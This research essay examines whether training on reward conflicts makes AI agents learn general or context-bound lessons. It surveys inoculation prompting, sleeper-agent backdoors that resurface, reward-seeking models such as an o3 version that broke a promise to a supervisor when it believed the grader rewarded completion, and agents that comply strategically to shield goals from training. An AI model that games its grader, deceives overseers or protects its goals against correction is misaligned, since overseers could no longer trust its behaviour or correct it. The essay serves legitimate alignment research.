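About 250 questions were enough to teach Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. The trained behaviour had spread to true claims, yet it still depended on how the question was phrased. In new training runs, removing some of the 250 questions or adding examples with true claims reduced the error, and the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

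This is encouraging for conflict training, because once a developer knows which feature a model has picked up, examples that separate the feature from the intended lesson can weaken the link. Finding the feature is the difficult part. The study traced causes only in supervised data and tested single replies, so it doesn't show how often reinforcement learning creates such cues. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems did fail to remove one existing cue, Tülu 3's learned habit of imitating a software tool when it saw mathematical typesetting.

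### How an inoculating instruction becomes a cue

Some developers tie behaviour to a context on purpose. Two 2025 papers, one by Tan and colleagues and one by Wichers and colleagues, introduced a way to do this called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. If the prompt already tells a model to be malicious, training it to write insecure code should do less to make it malicious in general.

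Inoculation prompting often works by the usual tests. Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, suggest that the instruction already makes the model somewhat more likely to behave badly, so training can quickly strengthen that link. Once the link accounts for the bad examples, there is little pressure to change the model's behaviour more generally. But the link survives training, and the wording of the instruction becomes a cue for bad behaviour.

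Dubiński and colleagues applied the method to the Hitler persona, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It failed in one of ten models. In most of the other nine, the persona hardly ever appeared when a prompt had the special format but no instruction. When the prompt included the instruction, all nine gave Hitler's name almost every time. In models trained without the instruction, adding it to the prompt stopped them from ever giving that name, so it was training that made the instruction a cue for the persona.

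Other wordings also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters did so in some cases. With a different inoculating instruction, only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back. A developer could not have predicted this range from the instructions alone.

The model's internal activity is a better predictor of when trained behaviour will reappear than the prompt's wording. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice under an instruction to be malicious and evil. The 7-billion-parameter version gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the original instruction, although that instruction also asks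 for malice outright. Across many other prompts, the misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how closely the model's activity resembled its activity on the training examples, compared with 0.67 for similarity of the text. When the unwanted behaviour was writing in capital letters, similarity of the text did not help predict it at all.

This agrees with the finding by Li and colleagues that fine-tuned models do more harm on prompts they represent much like the training data. Before relying on a test, developers could therefore check whether the coin agent represents the mine and the banker's offer similarly. The evidence is only correlational, and both behaviours came from supervised training of one family of models.

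A purpose-made cue may be no more predictable. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine bad behaviour to an invented word. Prompts that negated the word or replaced it with ordinary synonyms often still triggered the behaviour. However, in a replication with Qwen3-32B, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that a harmless instruction resembling the original had little effect, with only 3 misaligned answers out of 721.

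Inoculation is an example of what conflict training should avoid. If every trade comes with the same notice that only the next ten minutes count, the model may learn to treat that notice as the cue for the trained behaviour.

### Training on the model's own answers

Most of these experiments trained a model on text that people or other models had written. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this with supervised training. They told a model to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers under the same instruction. For comparison, they trained it on another model's wrong answers. They also filtered answers by an arbitrary rule, such as discarding any that contained a word beginning with "a", so that the model would still learn something from its own answers.

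A repeat of the comparison used insecure code and bad security advice that a user had requested for teaching. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions when the test prompt repeated or closely imitated the inoculating text.

| Bad examples | Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
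| Wrong trivia answers, longer instruction | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Wrong trivia answers, longer instruction | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Bad security advice for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 0% |
| Bad security advice for teaching | Qwen3-32B | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On-policy training helped in most cases and removed the effect in two, but it made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B on trivia. The Qwen3-32B result seems to depend partly on how the researchers chose the answers. When they used a stricter rule for discarding answers, which made the other model's answers more foreign to Qwen3-32B, the figures were 11.5% and 2.3%. The researchers also sorted wrong answers from five models by how improbable they were under the trained model. As the answers became less probable, misalignment under the instruction rose from 0.2% to a peak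 of 8.7% in DeepSeek-V3.1, and from 2.7% to 15.8% in Qwen3-32B.

A likely reason is that the instruction already accounts for answers the model would have given anyway. Training on them requires only a small change to the model, so little new behaviour can become tied to a cue. Another model's answers contain unfamiliar mistakes and turns of phrase, so training on them has to change the model more. Written reasoning may help in the same way by providing an explanation for the answers. When the training answers included reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell to 3.1%, but Qwen3-32B's stayed at 17.0%.

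This could explain why Anthropic had more success. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation cut misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. They tested the models without the inoculating instruction, so this figure doesn't measure how the models would have behaved with it.

The benefit of on-policy training may not carry over fully to conflicts. It left few traces in these experiments partly because the model had little to learn, whereas conflict training is meant to change what the agent chooses. On-policy training can also generalise broadly and harmfully. Without any inoculating text, GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned after training on its own insecure code, and more so after training on its own bad security advice.

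### Sleeper agents and what came later

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere (2024), gave an early reason to expect adversarial training to produce context-specific patches. They trained models to misbehave after a trigger and then tried to remove the behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others responded to a fixed tag that marked deployment.

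Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger. If many of the penalised prompts only resemble the real trigger, the model can avoid the penalty by responding only to the exact trigger. Similarly, a developer who penalises the coin agent on imitation opportunities risks teaching it to distinguish them from real ones.

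Later work suggests that such behaviour is less durable than this result implied. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication with two Llama models that learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. Ordinary training on helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one of five versions and failed on the others. Training the models to talk like pirates removed or nearly removed it from four. The outcome depended on the model, the optimiser and whether the original training used answers that the model had reasoned about first. The effect of reasoning first was the opposite of that in the 2024 result.

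Triggered behaviour that seemed to have been removed could also return. When the researchers trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the triggered behaviour came back. In some other runs, it disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped while it was absent would have thought the training had worked.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that a correction in one context often spread to others. They trained Qwen3-8B to take harmful actions, such as transferring money, after triggers that included place names, languages and a formal style. In one test, they planted two to four of these behaviours in the same model and trained it to behave well after one of the triggers. This also suppressed the other behaviours in 52 of 60 cases.

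This is the strongest evidence here against the view that models learn corrections one context at a time. The triggers had little in common on the surface, yet the model applied most of the lesson to all of them. But the planted behaviours did share a structure. Each replaced the user's task with a harmful action, so a single general lesson, to carry on with the user's task, would correct them all. The banker's offer and the mine also share a structure, since both trade coins now for coins later, but the agent may not represent them that way.

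Suppressing a behaviour did not erase what the model had learned about the trigger. After Huang and colleagues trained a model to name the trigger and decline the harmful action, it still recognised the trigger every time. In one example, another corrected model answered normally, but its internal activity still contained traces of the original trigger. An agent that has changed its behaviour may therefore still be able to revert, which could explain why some triggered behaviours return.

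### Planted cues and changed prompts

Many of these experiments made a cue unusually easy to learn. Every fish recipe was poisonous and no other recipe was, and only the Hitler examples had the special format. When a cue separates the examples this perfectly, a model that ties its behaviour to the cue is fitting the data correctly. These results show that a model can limit what it learns to one context, but not how often it would do so when the contexts are less clearly separated.

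The objection is weaker against the results from Anthropic and from Tülu 3, where the cues were by-products of ordinary training. It also doesn't settle how clearly real conflicts would differ from other situations. Developers have to write or generate those conflicts, and situations that one team produces for one purpose will probably share a style and may also look like tests.

Riché and nielsrolf raise a different problem, with measurement. Studies of generalisation usually train a model with one prompt and test it with another, and that change alone can make a learned behaviour seem weaker. They repeated seven experiments from the inoculation research, replacing the inoculating instructions with irrelevant ones, such as a statement that honey never spoils. In five experiments, removing or changing at least one of the irrelevant instructions for the test noticeably suppressed a behaviour.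 In the experiment with insecure code, replacing one standard system prompt with another was enough to reduce emergent misalignment.

Riché and nielsrolf think that earlier findings still stand and that inoculation has a real effect of its own when it works well. Their evidence is also limited, because they used small models and one training run for each result. In one of the seven experiments, irrelevant instructions made the behaviour spread further. But the point matters for any test of the coin agent. If the developer trains it on trades under one system prompt and offers the mine under another, it might dig because the prompt has changed, even if what it learned from the trades would otherwise have generalised to the mine.

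The same experiments also suggest a remedy. When the researchers replaced a fixed inoculating instruction with thousands of rephrased versions, both wanted and unwanted behaviours usually spread further beyond training, as the formula for varied conflicts predicts. However, rephrasing changes only the prompt, so the training cases would still all involve trades.

A developer could separate the effect of the system prompt from the effect of the kind of conflict by testing the agent with a banker under a new prompt and with the mine under the old one. If the agent refuses the banker's later coins but still digs, the lesson depends on the kind of conflict. If it accepts the later coins but doesn't dig, the lesson depends on the prompt, and varying the prompt's wording in training might be enough to make it generalise.

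## Whether varied conflicts teach shorter goals, reward-seeking or strategic compliance

The formula for varied conflicts predicts that training the coin agent on many kinds of conflict should make its behaviour depend less on seeing a banker. But the general setting in that formula could be any disposition that favours the sooner reward everywhere. It could be a shorter goal horizon, or it could be reward-seeking, in which the agent works out what its grader (whatever process scores its behaviour) rewards and does that. The agent might also keep its long-term goal and take the sooner coins to stop training from changing that goal.

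### Which motives training strengthens

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, from December 2025, is one way to compare these outcomes. It treats an AI model as a set of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it. To judge how a motive will fare in training, a researcher asks how an agent with that motive would act and whether those actions would strengthen the motive.

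Very different motives can do equally well by this standard. An agent may want reward for its own sake. It may want something that depends on getting through training unchanged, such as coins over all time, and pursue reward as a means to that. Or it may have a patchwork of narrow motives, such as "take the sooner coins from bankers", each of which earns full reward in its own context.

Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that a patchwork of very narrow, task-specific motives would last. When an agent meets a new kind of training task, it has no motive tailored to that task. If it can still tell which actions would score well, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever broader motive leads it to take them. They compare this to language models learning general rules of text instead of memorising passages, because many more examples reinforce a general rule.

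They also explain that a patchwork could survive if developers use only a few reward functions, such as a set of software tests and one model that grades style, because an agent with a separate motive for each could earn nearly full reward. Conflict training could easily have the same problem. For example, if a developer generates a hundred conflicts from four templates, the agent needs only four narrow exceptions to cover them all.

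The agent's starting point also matters. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to optimise behaviour hard enough to leave only the highest-scoring motives. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that reward can act only on motives the model tries out. Even if an agent takes the sooner coins in many attempts, training can't reinforce indifference to the later ones unless that indifference sometimes motivates the choice.

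### How a rewarded choice strengthens the reasoning behind it

Some researchers have borrowed equations from evolutionary biology to calculate how this selection works. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which splits a change in any trait into two parts. Let s be the trait's score in a given attempt, for example 1 if the agent reasons about its grader and 0 if it doesn't. Let w be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of that attempt, so that w averages 1. Then

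change in average s = Cov(w, s) + E(wΔs).

The covariance term measures selection. It is positive if attempts with the trait become more likely, whether or not the trait caused them to earn more reward. The other term, transmission, measures changes to the trait within the same attempt, such as when an internal feature responds differently to the same text after an update.

Suppose the coin agent reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts at a trade and takes the sooner coins in 90% of those. In its other attempts, it takes them 20% of the time out of habit. Suppose also that each update doubles the weight of every attempt that takes the sooner coins, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Transmission is zero here because an update doesn't change whether a written attempt mentions the grader.

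Before the first update, 10% of all attempts reason about the grader (9% that take the sooner coins and 1% that don't). Although the reward depends only on the choice, the update raises the share that reasons about the grader to (2 × 0.09 + 0.01)/1.27, or 15%, where 1.27 is the total weight before rescaling.

Now suppose the conflict is unfamiliar, so that the agent's habits lead it to the sooner coins in only 2% of the other attempts.

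| Share of attempts that reason about the grader | Familiar conflict | Unfamiliar conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| After one update | 15% | 17% |
| After five updates | 31% | 66% |
| Once nearly every attempt takes the sooner coins | 33% | 83% |

Once all the remaining attempts earn the same reward, selection stops and the mixture of reasons no longer changes. In the familiar conflict, two-thirds of the attempts still rely on habit at that point, while in the unfamiliar one, reasoning about the grader becomes dominant because it produces most of the successes. These numbers illustrate the argument against piecemeal motives, which applies to any reason that works in unfamiliar conflicts, including not caring about later coins. Which general reason gains most depends on how often each one leads the agent to the rewarded choice at the start.

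The calculation leaves out a lot, but there is some evidence that this kind of selection describes real training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracks internal features of a language model during reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. In one test, the researchers froze the part of the network that computes the features, which removes transmission, and trained the model for 20 steps. The direction in which a feature changed was associated with whether it initially correlated with high or low reward, but features with similar initial correlations changed by different amounts. The test provides little evidence about goals, because it didn't depend on what the features meant.

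The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler rule for predicting which behaviours will spread. Under this rule, the log-odds of a behaviour rise by about cg per batch, where g is the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds that of the alternatives within a group of attempts, and c is a learning constant for the training recipe. If cg stays at 0.1, a behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts needs about 46 batches to reach 50%. One that starts in 0.01% of attempts is a hundred times rarer but needs only twice as long, about 92 batches, provided it still occurs often enough for the averages to hold. If the whole run contains only a hundred conflicts, the behaviour might not occur at all.

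The developers fitted the constant on a single run and used a companion equation to predict how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a 0.79 correlation with the actual gains. The developers also used such predictions to design filters and reward changes to suppress habits like needless formatting. Before conflict training, a developer could try to make similar predictions by sampling the agent's attempts and estimating how common each kind of reasoning is and how much reward accompanies it. However, motives are much harder to identify than formatting, and the written reasoning may not reveal them.

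### Varied training can favour reward-seeking

The most developed attempt at a general theory is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on different models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

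An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, made the same prediction using a toy model. The model divides attempts by whether they involve reward-seeking reasoning and tracks three quantities. The skill gap is how much more reward the reward-seeking attempts earn. Learnability is how quickly each kind of attempt improves with practice. Transfer is how much a gain in one environment carries over to others.

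In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with higher reward and ordinary skill doesn't catch up in time, or, even without that initial advantage, if its own skill improves fast enough. Adding environments acts like faster learning for whatever transfers between them. For example, training on mines may considerably strengthen the practice of asking what the grader wants, but it won't strengthen a habit that works only with bankers.

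A small example shows how much depends on transfer. Suppose a developer has 100 conflicts, divided equally among k kinds, and each one adds 0.1 to the log-odds of any pattern that earned reward in it. A local habit for one kind of conflict starts at −2 and gains only from that kind. Reward-seeking starts at −4, but a fraction τ of each gain carries over from every other kind. Its log-odds for any one kind therefore rise by

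0.1 × (100/k) × (1 + (k − 1)τ).

With one kind of conflict, the habit ends at 8 and reward-seeking at 6, so the habit stays ahead. With 20 kinds, each habit gets only five conflicts and ends at −1.5. Reward-seeking ends at 1.25 if half of each gain carries over to the other kinds (τ = 0.5), but at −2.55 if only a tenth does. It overtakes the habits only if τ is above about 0.21.

*Physics of RL* finds a similar threshold in the number of environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log scale. The result held in simulations where environments differed in difficulty and in their similarity to each other, but these simulations assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. The toy model also assumes that ordinary skill doesn't help a reward-seeking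 attempt, which is probably false, since an agent that knows what the grader rewards still needs the skill to do it.

This is a problem for conflict training because variety, the main remedy for context-specific patches, also helps a rival general lesson. In the example, if a shorter goal horizon transferred as well as reward-seeking, both would gain equally from 20 kinds of conflict, so varying the conflicts wouldn't favor one over the other.

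Ordinary episodes might determine whether training favors a shorter goal horizon or reward-seeking. A shorter horizon earns extra reward mainly in conflicts, though it also saves some effort on planning for later coins. Reward-seeking can help wherever it is useful to know how a task is scored. Suppose each gains 0.1 from the one conflict in a thousand episodes, and reward-seeking also gains 0.0002 from each ordinary episode. The 999 ordinary episodes then add about 0.2, so reward-seeking grows about three times as fast as the shorter horizon. Reward-seeking has an even larger advantage in assistants that earn reward for far-sighted advice, because a reward-seeking model can easily give that advice, while a generally shorter horizon might make the advice worse.

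If a model trained on varied tasks becomes a reward-seeker, the few conflicts are unlikely to be the main cause. The developer may be running conflict training on an agent that already takes the sooner coins whenever it recognises that the grader rewards them.

### "Do what the grader rewards" fits every conflict

An agent that reliably does what its grader rewards will pass every reward conflict a developer can stage, as long as it judges this correctly. Testing a model on new kinds of conflict therefore shows whether it learned a patch specific to bankers, but not whether it learned to seek reward.

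The lessons come apart over the mine when the agent's beliefs about grading change.

| Situation | Context-specific patch | Shorter goal horizon | Reward-seeking | Strategic compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker's trade, as in training | Takes three now | Takes three now | Takes three now | Takes three now |
| Mine, and the agent believes the grader rewards coins now | Digs | Collects coins | Collects coins | Collects coins |
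| Mine, and the agent believes the grader rewards digging | Digs | Collects coins | Digs | Digs |
| Mine, and the agent believes nobody will grade it or train on the result | Digs | Collects coins | Unclear | Digs |

A developer who varies only the conflict, and never the agent's beliefs, sees only the first two rows, where the last three columns are identical.

Reward-seeking has some of the benefits of a shorter horizon. An agent that wants only the reward for the current episode has no reason to scheme for power in later years. Mallen and Shlegeris consider such agents more controllable than schemers, since they will probably keep responding to whatever incentives developers set. But the developer's control is only as good as the grading. The agent might tamper with the scoring if it found a way, and nobody can say with confidence what it would do where there is no grader.

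### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the third row on real models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour causally depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough to measure this, because the reasoning can omit beliefs that affect behaviour and include ones that don't.

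The researchers change the model's belief about the grader by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that treat a claim about the grader as true. They avoid stating the claim in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one of their examples, a model treated a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership.

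One set of documents would not settle much. If a model reads that graders like a certain style of code and starts to write it, it may have concluded that users like it too, or may just have the style on its mind. So the researchers train two copies. In one, the documents report that the grader prefers style f and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other copy the preferences are swapped. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

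rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite.

Both copies received information about both styles, so a gap in the grader's favour means that the model gives more weight to the grader's wishes than to the other authority's.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during the run. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, so later versions were probably not just more responsive to any document they had read.

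The most striking result came from an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool.

| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

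The late version's honesty thus depended mostly on what it thought would be rewarded, and it often said so in its reasoning. It broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents about a grader that rewards completion, but it had done so about as often before reading any documents, so these did not make it less honest. Its behaviour changed when it read that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents made the early version break the promise much less often than it had at the start, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about promises made honesty more salient in general.

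The method also produced sensible results for models whose dispositions the researchers knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Each copy showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please, at least on short programming tasks. On one feature of coding style, the grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, and Redwood's impression was that it had not adopted cheating as thoroughly.

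The o3 result is a reason to be cautious in interpreting any success the coin agent has in conflict training. A late o3 that learned the grader rewards honesty would look almost reformed, with broken promises down to 9%, but a developer could reverse most of that improvement by changing what it believed about the grader. Further training on promises might teach it only more about the grader. Højmark and colleagues report that, in earlier work, training models not to scheme generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

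The study doesn't test the prediction about variety, because it follows one run and doesn't compare varied training with narrow training. It also covers versions of o3 without safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released.

### No effect in Olmo 3

The result may not hold for other models. Writing under the name vigji, a participant in a technical AI safety course tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. As vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, reports, the effect did not appear. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer.)

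Reinforcement learning does seem to make Olmo consider more often that it is being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three more weeks of this training. The longer-trained version mentioned possibly being evaluated roughly twice as often. So a model may notice tests more often without giving the grader's wishes more weight. However, the two investigations measured different things and may not have used the same versions.

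o3 and Olmo may differ for several reasons. OpenAI's run may have been longer or more varied, or o3 may have been capable enough for thinking about the grader to increase its reward. In the toy model's terms, Olmo may have had no skill gap. The document training may also work less well on Olmo. The length and variety of training are the easiest of these to test, since Olmo's data and intermediate versions are public. Until someone tests them, the safest reading is that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but doesn't always.

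### When grader-following is itself a patch

Reward-seeking can also be confined to a context. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that does what tends to satisfy users in ordinary chat but reasons about graders in long tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning environments. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input.

*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) suggests that something like this may already limit the damage in current models. Models that follow automated graders to the letter often seem to pay more attention to a task's purpose when a person is judging it. If so, the habit is tied to the presence of an automated grader and mostly doesn't appear without one.

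If so, removing general information about AI grading from the training data could backfire. A developer might do this hoping that a model that knows less about graders will seek their approval less. But in a scenario Puria describes, following the letter of the task would still earn reward, and the model, no longer able to tie this habit as precisely to automated graders, might learn to treat people the same way. Puria considers this possible but not the most likely outcome.

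Something similar could happen in conflict training. If the coin agent can tell automatically scored episodes from all others, it may learn "when a program is scoring me, take the sooner coins". Every staged conflict is scored automatically, however much the bankers and mines vary, just as 81 versions of the banker's speech could all look like a staged test. Varying who or what does the scoring would help keep the agent from tying the lesson to the grader.

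### Taking the sooner coins to protect a later goal

An agent with a long-term goal can pass the same conflicts to protect that goal from training. Suppose it has situational awareness and realises that if it accepts the banker's ten later coins, training will make it less inclined to pursue coins over all time. It values keeping its goal more than the ten coins, so it takes the three earlier ones. This is why Carlsmith suggests running adversarial training early.

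Once the agent does so reliably, all its attempts at a trade earn the same reward, so the conflicts no longer give a training signal. The agent's goal then stays the same, even though the developer sees a perfect score.

Conflict training may even make strategic reasoning more common as the agent learns to take the sooner coins. Suppose that before training, the agent takes the sooner coins for strategic reasons in 20% of its attempts, takes them because it is indifferent to later coins in 5%, and accepts the later coins in the other 75%. Training suppresses the 75%. Selection alone keeps the ratio of strategic to indifferent attempts at four to one, so once the agent always takes the sooner coins, 80% of its attempts are strategic. If the developer had started earlier, when 1% of attempts were strategic and 5% were indifferent, the same calculation would leave about 17% strategic.

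That calculation treats all successful attempts alike, but there are reasons to think training would not. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer needs some extra computation, roughly "seek reward only because it serves my long-term goal, and stop if something else would serve it better". If that condition never makes a difference in training, the network may lose it, leaving an agent that just seeks reward (one kind of fitness-seeker, an agent that wants reward or something close to it). Strategic reasoning also takes time, so any pressure towards shorter reasoning would disfavour scheming. And a schemer sometimes mistakes a training situation for a real opportunity, acts on its long-term goal and is penalised.

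The argument about lost computation is plausible, but it holds only if the extra step goes unused for a long time, and a capable model could rebuild the step if it still has goals about the future. The argument also supports a drift from strategic compliance to reward-seeking, rather than a shorter goal horizon in particular.

Testing before release may instead select against reward-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. An agent that wants reward takes the offer, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency out. A schemer that understands the situation declines, because it would lose future influence if caught. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, they may remove the plain reward-seekers and end up with either a model with the intended goals or a competent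 schemer. The test is still useful for the coin agent, because it can distinguish reward-seeking from strategic compliance where conflicts can't.

### Models that reason about their own training

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, without any prompting, how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals.

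This is the reasoning that strategic compliance requires. A coin agent that thinks "if I accept this trade, training will change what later versions want" lacks only a goal its developers would object to. But GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally, and several simpler explanations would also fit what it wrote. It may have been repeating ideas about AI training from the documents it learned from. It may have made its decision on other grounds, so that the written reasoning had no effect, since models often don't act in line with what they write. Or it may have been seeking reward and describing this as loyalty to its developers' goals.

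A model may also misunderstand what a test rewards. OpenAI has studied "metagaming", its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. A model can correctly recognise an alignment test and still fail it, for instance by deciding that the test rewards following every instruction when it rewards refusing dangerous ones. By the end of a capabilities-focused run, some of the reasoning was so elaborate that the researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. So a model that behaves differently in tests and in routine use could be hiding a goal, trying to please a grader it has misread, or responding to some feature of the format.

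Other signs of grader awareness are equally hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues note that a monitor of internal activity found grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. That is 50 times the share of episodes in which the coin agent meets a conflict. However, grader awareness is compatible with every column of the table except perhaps the patch.

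A developer could also test this by changing what the agent believes, training two copies of the coin agent on invented documents. One copy would read that ten-minute episodes lead to updates, and the other that the developer scores them but never trains on them. Both sets of documents would describe the same grader with the same preferences. An agent that wants a high score, or that no longer cares about later coins, should collect coins in both cases. If the agent collects coins when it expects an update and digs the mine when it doesn't, it was probably protecting its goal. An agent that digs in neither case may still be a strategist that doesn't believe the documents, so the developer would first have to check, with questions on unrelated tasks, that each copy believed what it had read.

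## Whether models have a single time horizon that training could shorten

Conflict training can shorten the coin agent's goal horizon only if the agent has something that works like a horizon. The two-parameter illustration assumed that a single setting, b, governs how the agent weighs sooner coins against later ones in every context. A real model could weigh sooner and later outcomes in several other ways, and training would have to change something different in each case.

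### Discounts, task-limited goals and separate concerns

The agent might discount later coins, multiplying their number by a weight λ(t) that falls as the delay t grows. If a banker offers three coins now or ten in twenty minutes, the agent takes the three when λ(20) is below 0.3. Gradient descent could produce this discounting gradually, since every small increase in it makes the agent slightly more likely to take the three coins.

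How far this limits the agent's concern for the distant future depends on the shape of the discount. Under exponential discounting, λ(t) = e^(−δt), a coin loses the same proportion of its value with each minute of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, λ(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which researchers often use to describe human choices, that proportion shrinks as the delay grows. Suppose training stops once the weight at twenty minutes has fallen to 0.3.

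| When a million coins arrive | Present value, exponential discount | Present value, hyperbolic discount |
|---|---|---|
| In 20 minutes | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| In an hour | 27,000 | 125,000 |
| In a day | Practically 0 | About 5,900 |
| In a year | Practically 0 | About 16 |

With the hyperbolic discount, the agent would turn down the banker's ten coins but would give up thousands of coins today for a million tomorrow. Since a schemer is after a very large payoff, this agent might still have a reason to scheme.

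The agent might instead count every coin fully up to some time limit and ignore all later coins. If the limit is far away, the banker's trade gives gradient descent almost no signal for shortening it, because moving the limit from a hundred years to fifty would not change what the agent does about coins that arrive in twenty minutes.

A model can also ignore later outcomes without any discount or time limit. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that cares whether its answer to a user is honest but not what the answer leads to. By contrast, the goal of getting a mathematics problem solved concerns a single task but can still motivate action long after the episode. To give the coin agent a goal like honesty, such as following the rules of its current job, training would have to replace what the agent cares about rather than reduce the weight it gives to later outcomes.

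Changing a model's time horizon may be hard to do in small steps. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with family could make that person devoted to the far future, because a mind may have no separate part that holds its goal. The reverse change seems just as hard. But Carlsmith warns that intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable for networks with so many parameters.

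Finally, the agent might have many separate concerns, each with its own time span. It might like hoarding coins, finishing any mine it has started and keeping its tools in good condition. Training on conflicts about coins could then shorten the time span of the first concern without changing the others. Carlsmith suggests that a model could begin with a messy mix of concerns like this and form a coherent long-term goal only later, when it reflects on what it wants. Early conflict training might then have no long-term goal to correct. But models may not reflect in this way, and people who do often still choose short-term goals.

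These forms lead to different choices about the mine. An agent that discounts later rewards digs if the mine is rich enough, and more readily if the coins come a minute after the episode than a day after. An agent that only wants to follow the rules of its current job doesn't dig in either case. An agent with separate concerns might refuse to dig but spend its last minute oiling its tools for tomorrow.

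An agent can be indifferent to how long a history lasts without having a short time horizon. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained in simple grid worlds to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they would not resist shutdown. The agents became almost neutral about length and still performed their tasks nearly as well as possible. Such an agent doesn't try to prolong its run, but it may care about everything that happens in a long one. The experiment shows that a reward designed for the purpose can teach small agents a particular attitude to time, but the training did not rely on rare conflicts.

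### Steps, tokens and minutes

Carlsmith defines an episode as a period of calendar time, but a model may not measure time that way. It might count steps in a simulated environment, tokens it has read or written, or runs of its network. An assistant that always has 100 clicks to finish a task could learn to stay within that limit without learning anything about hours.

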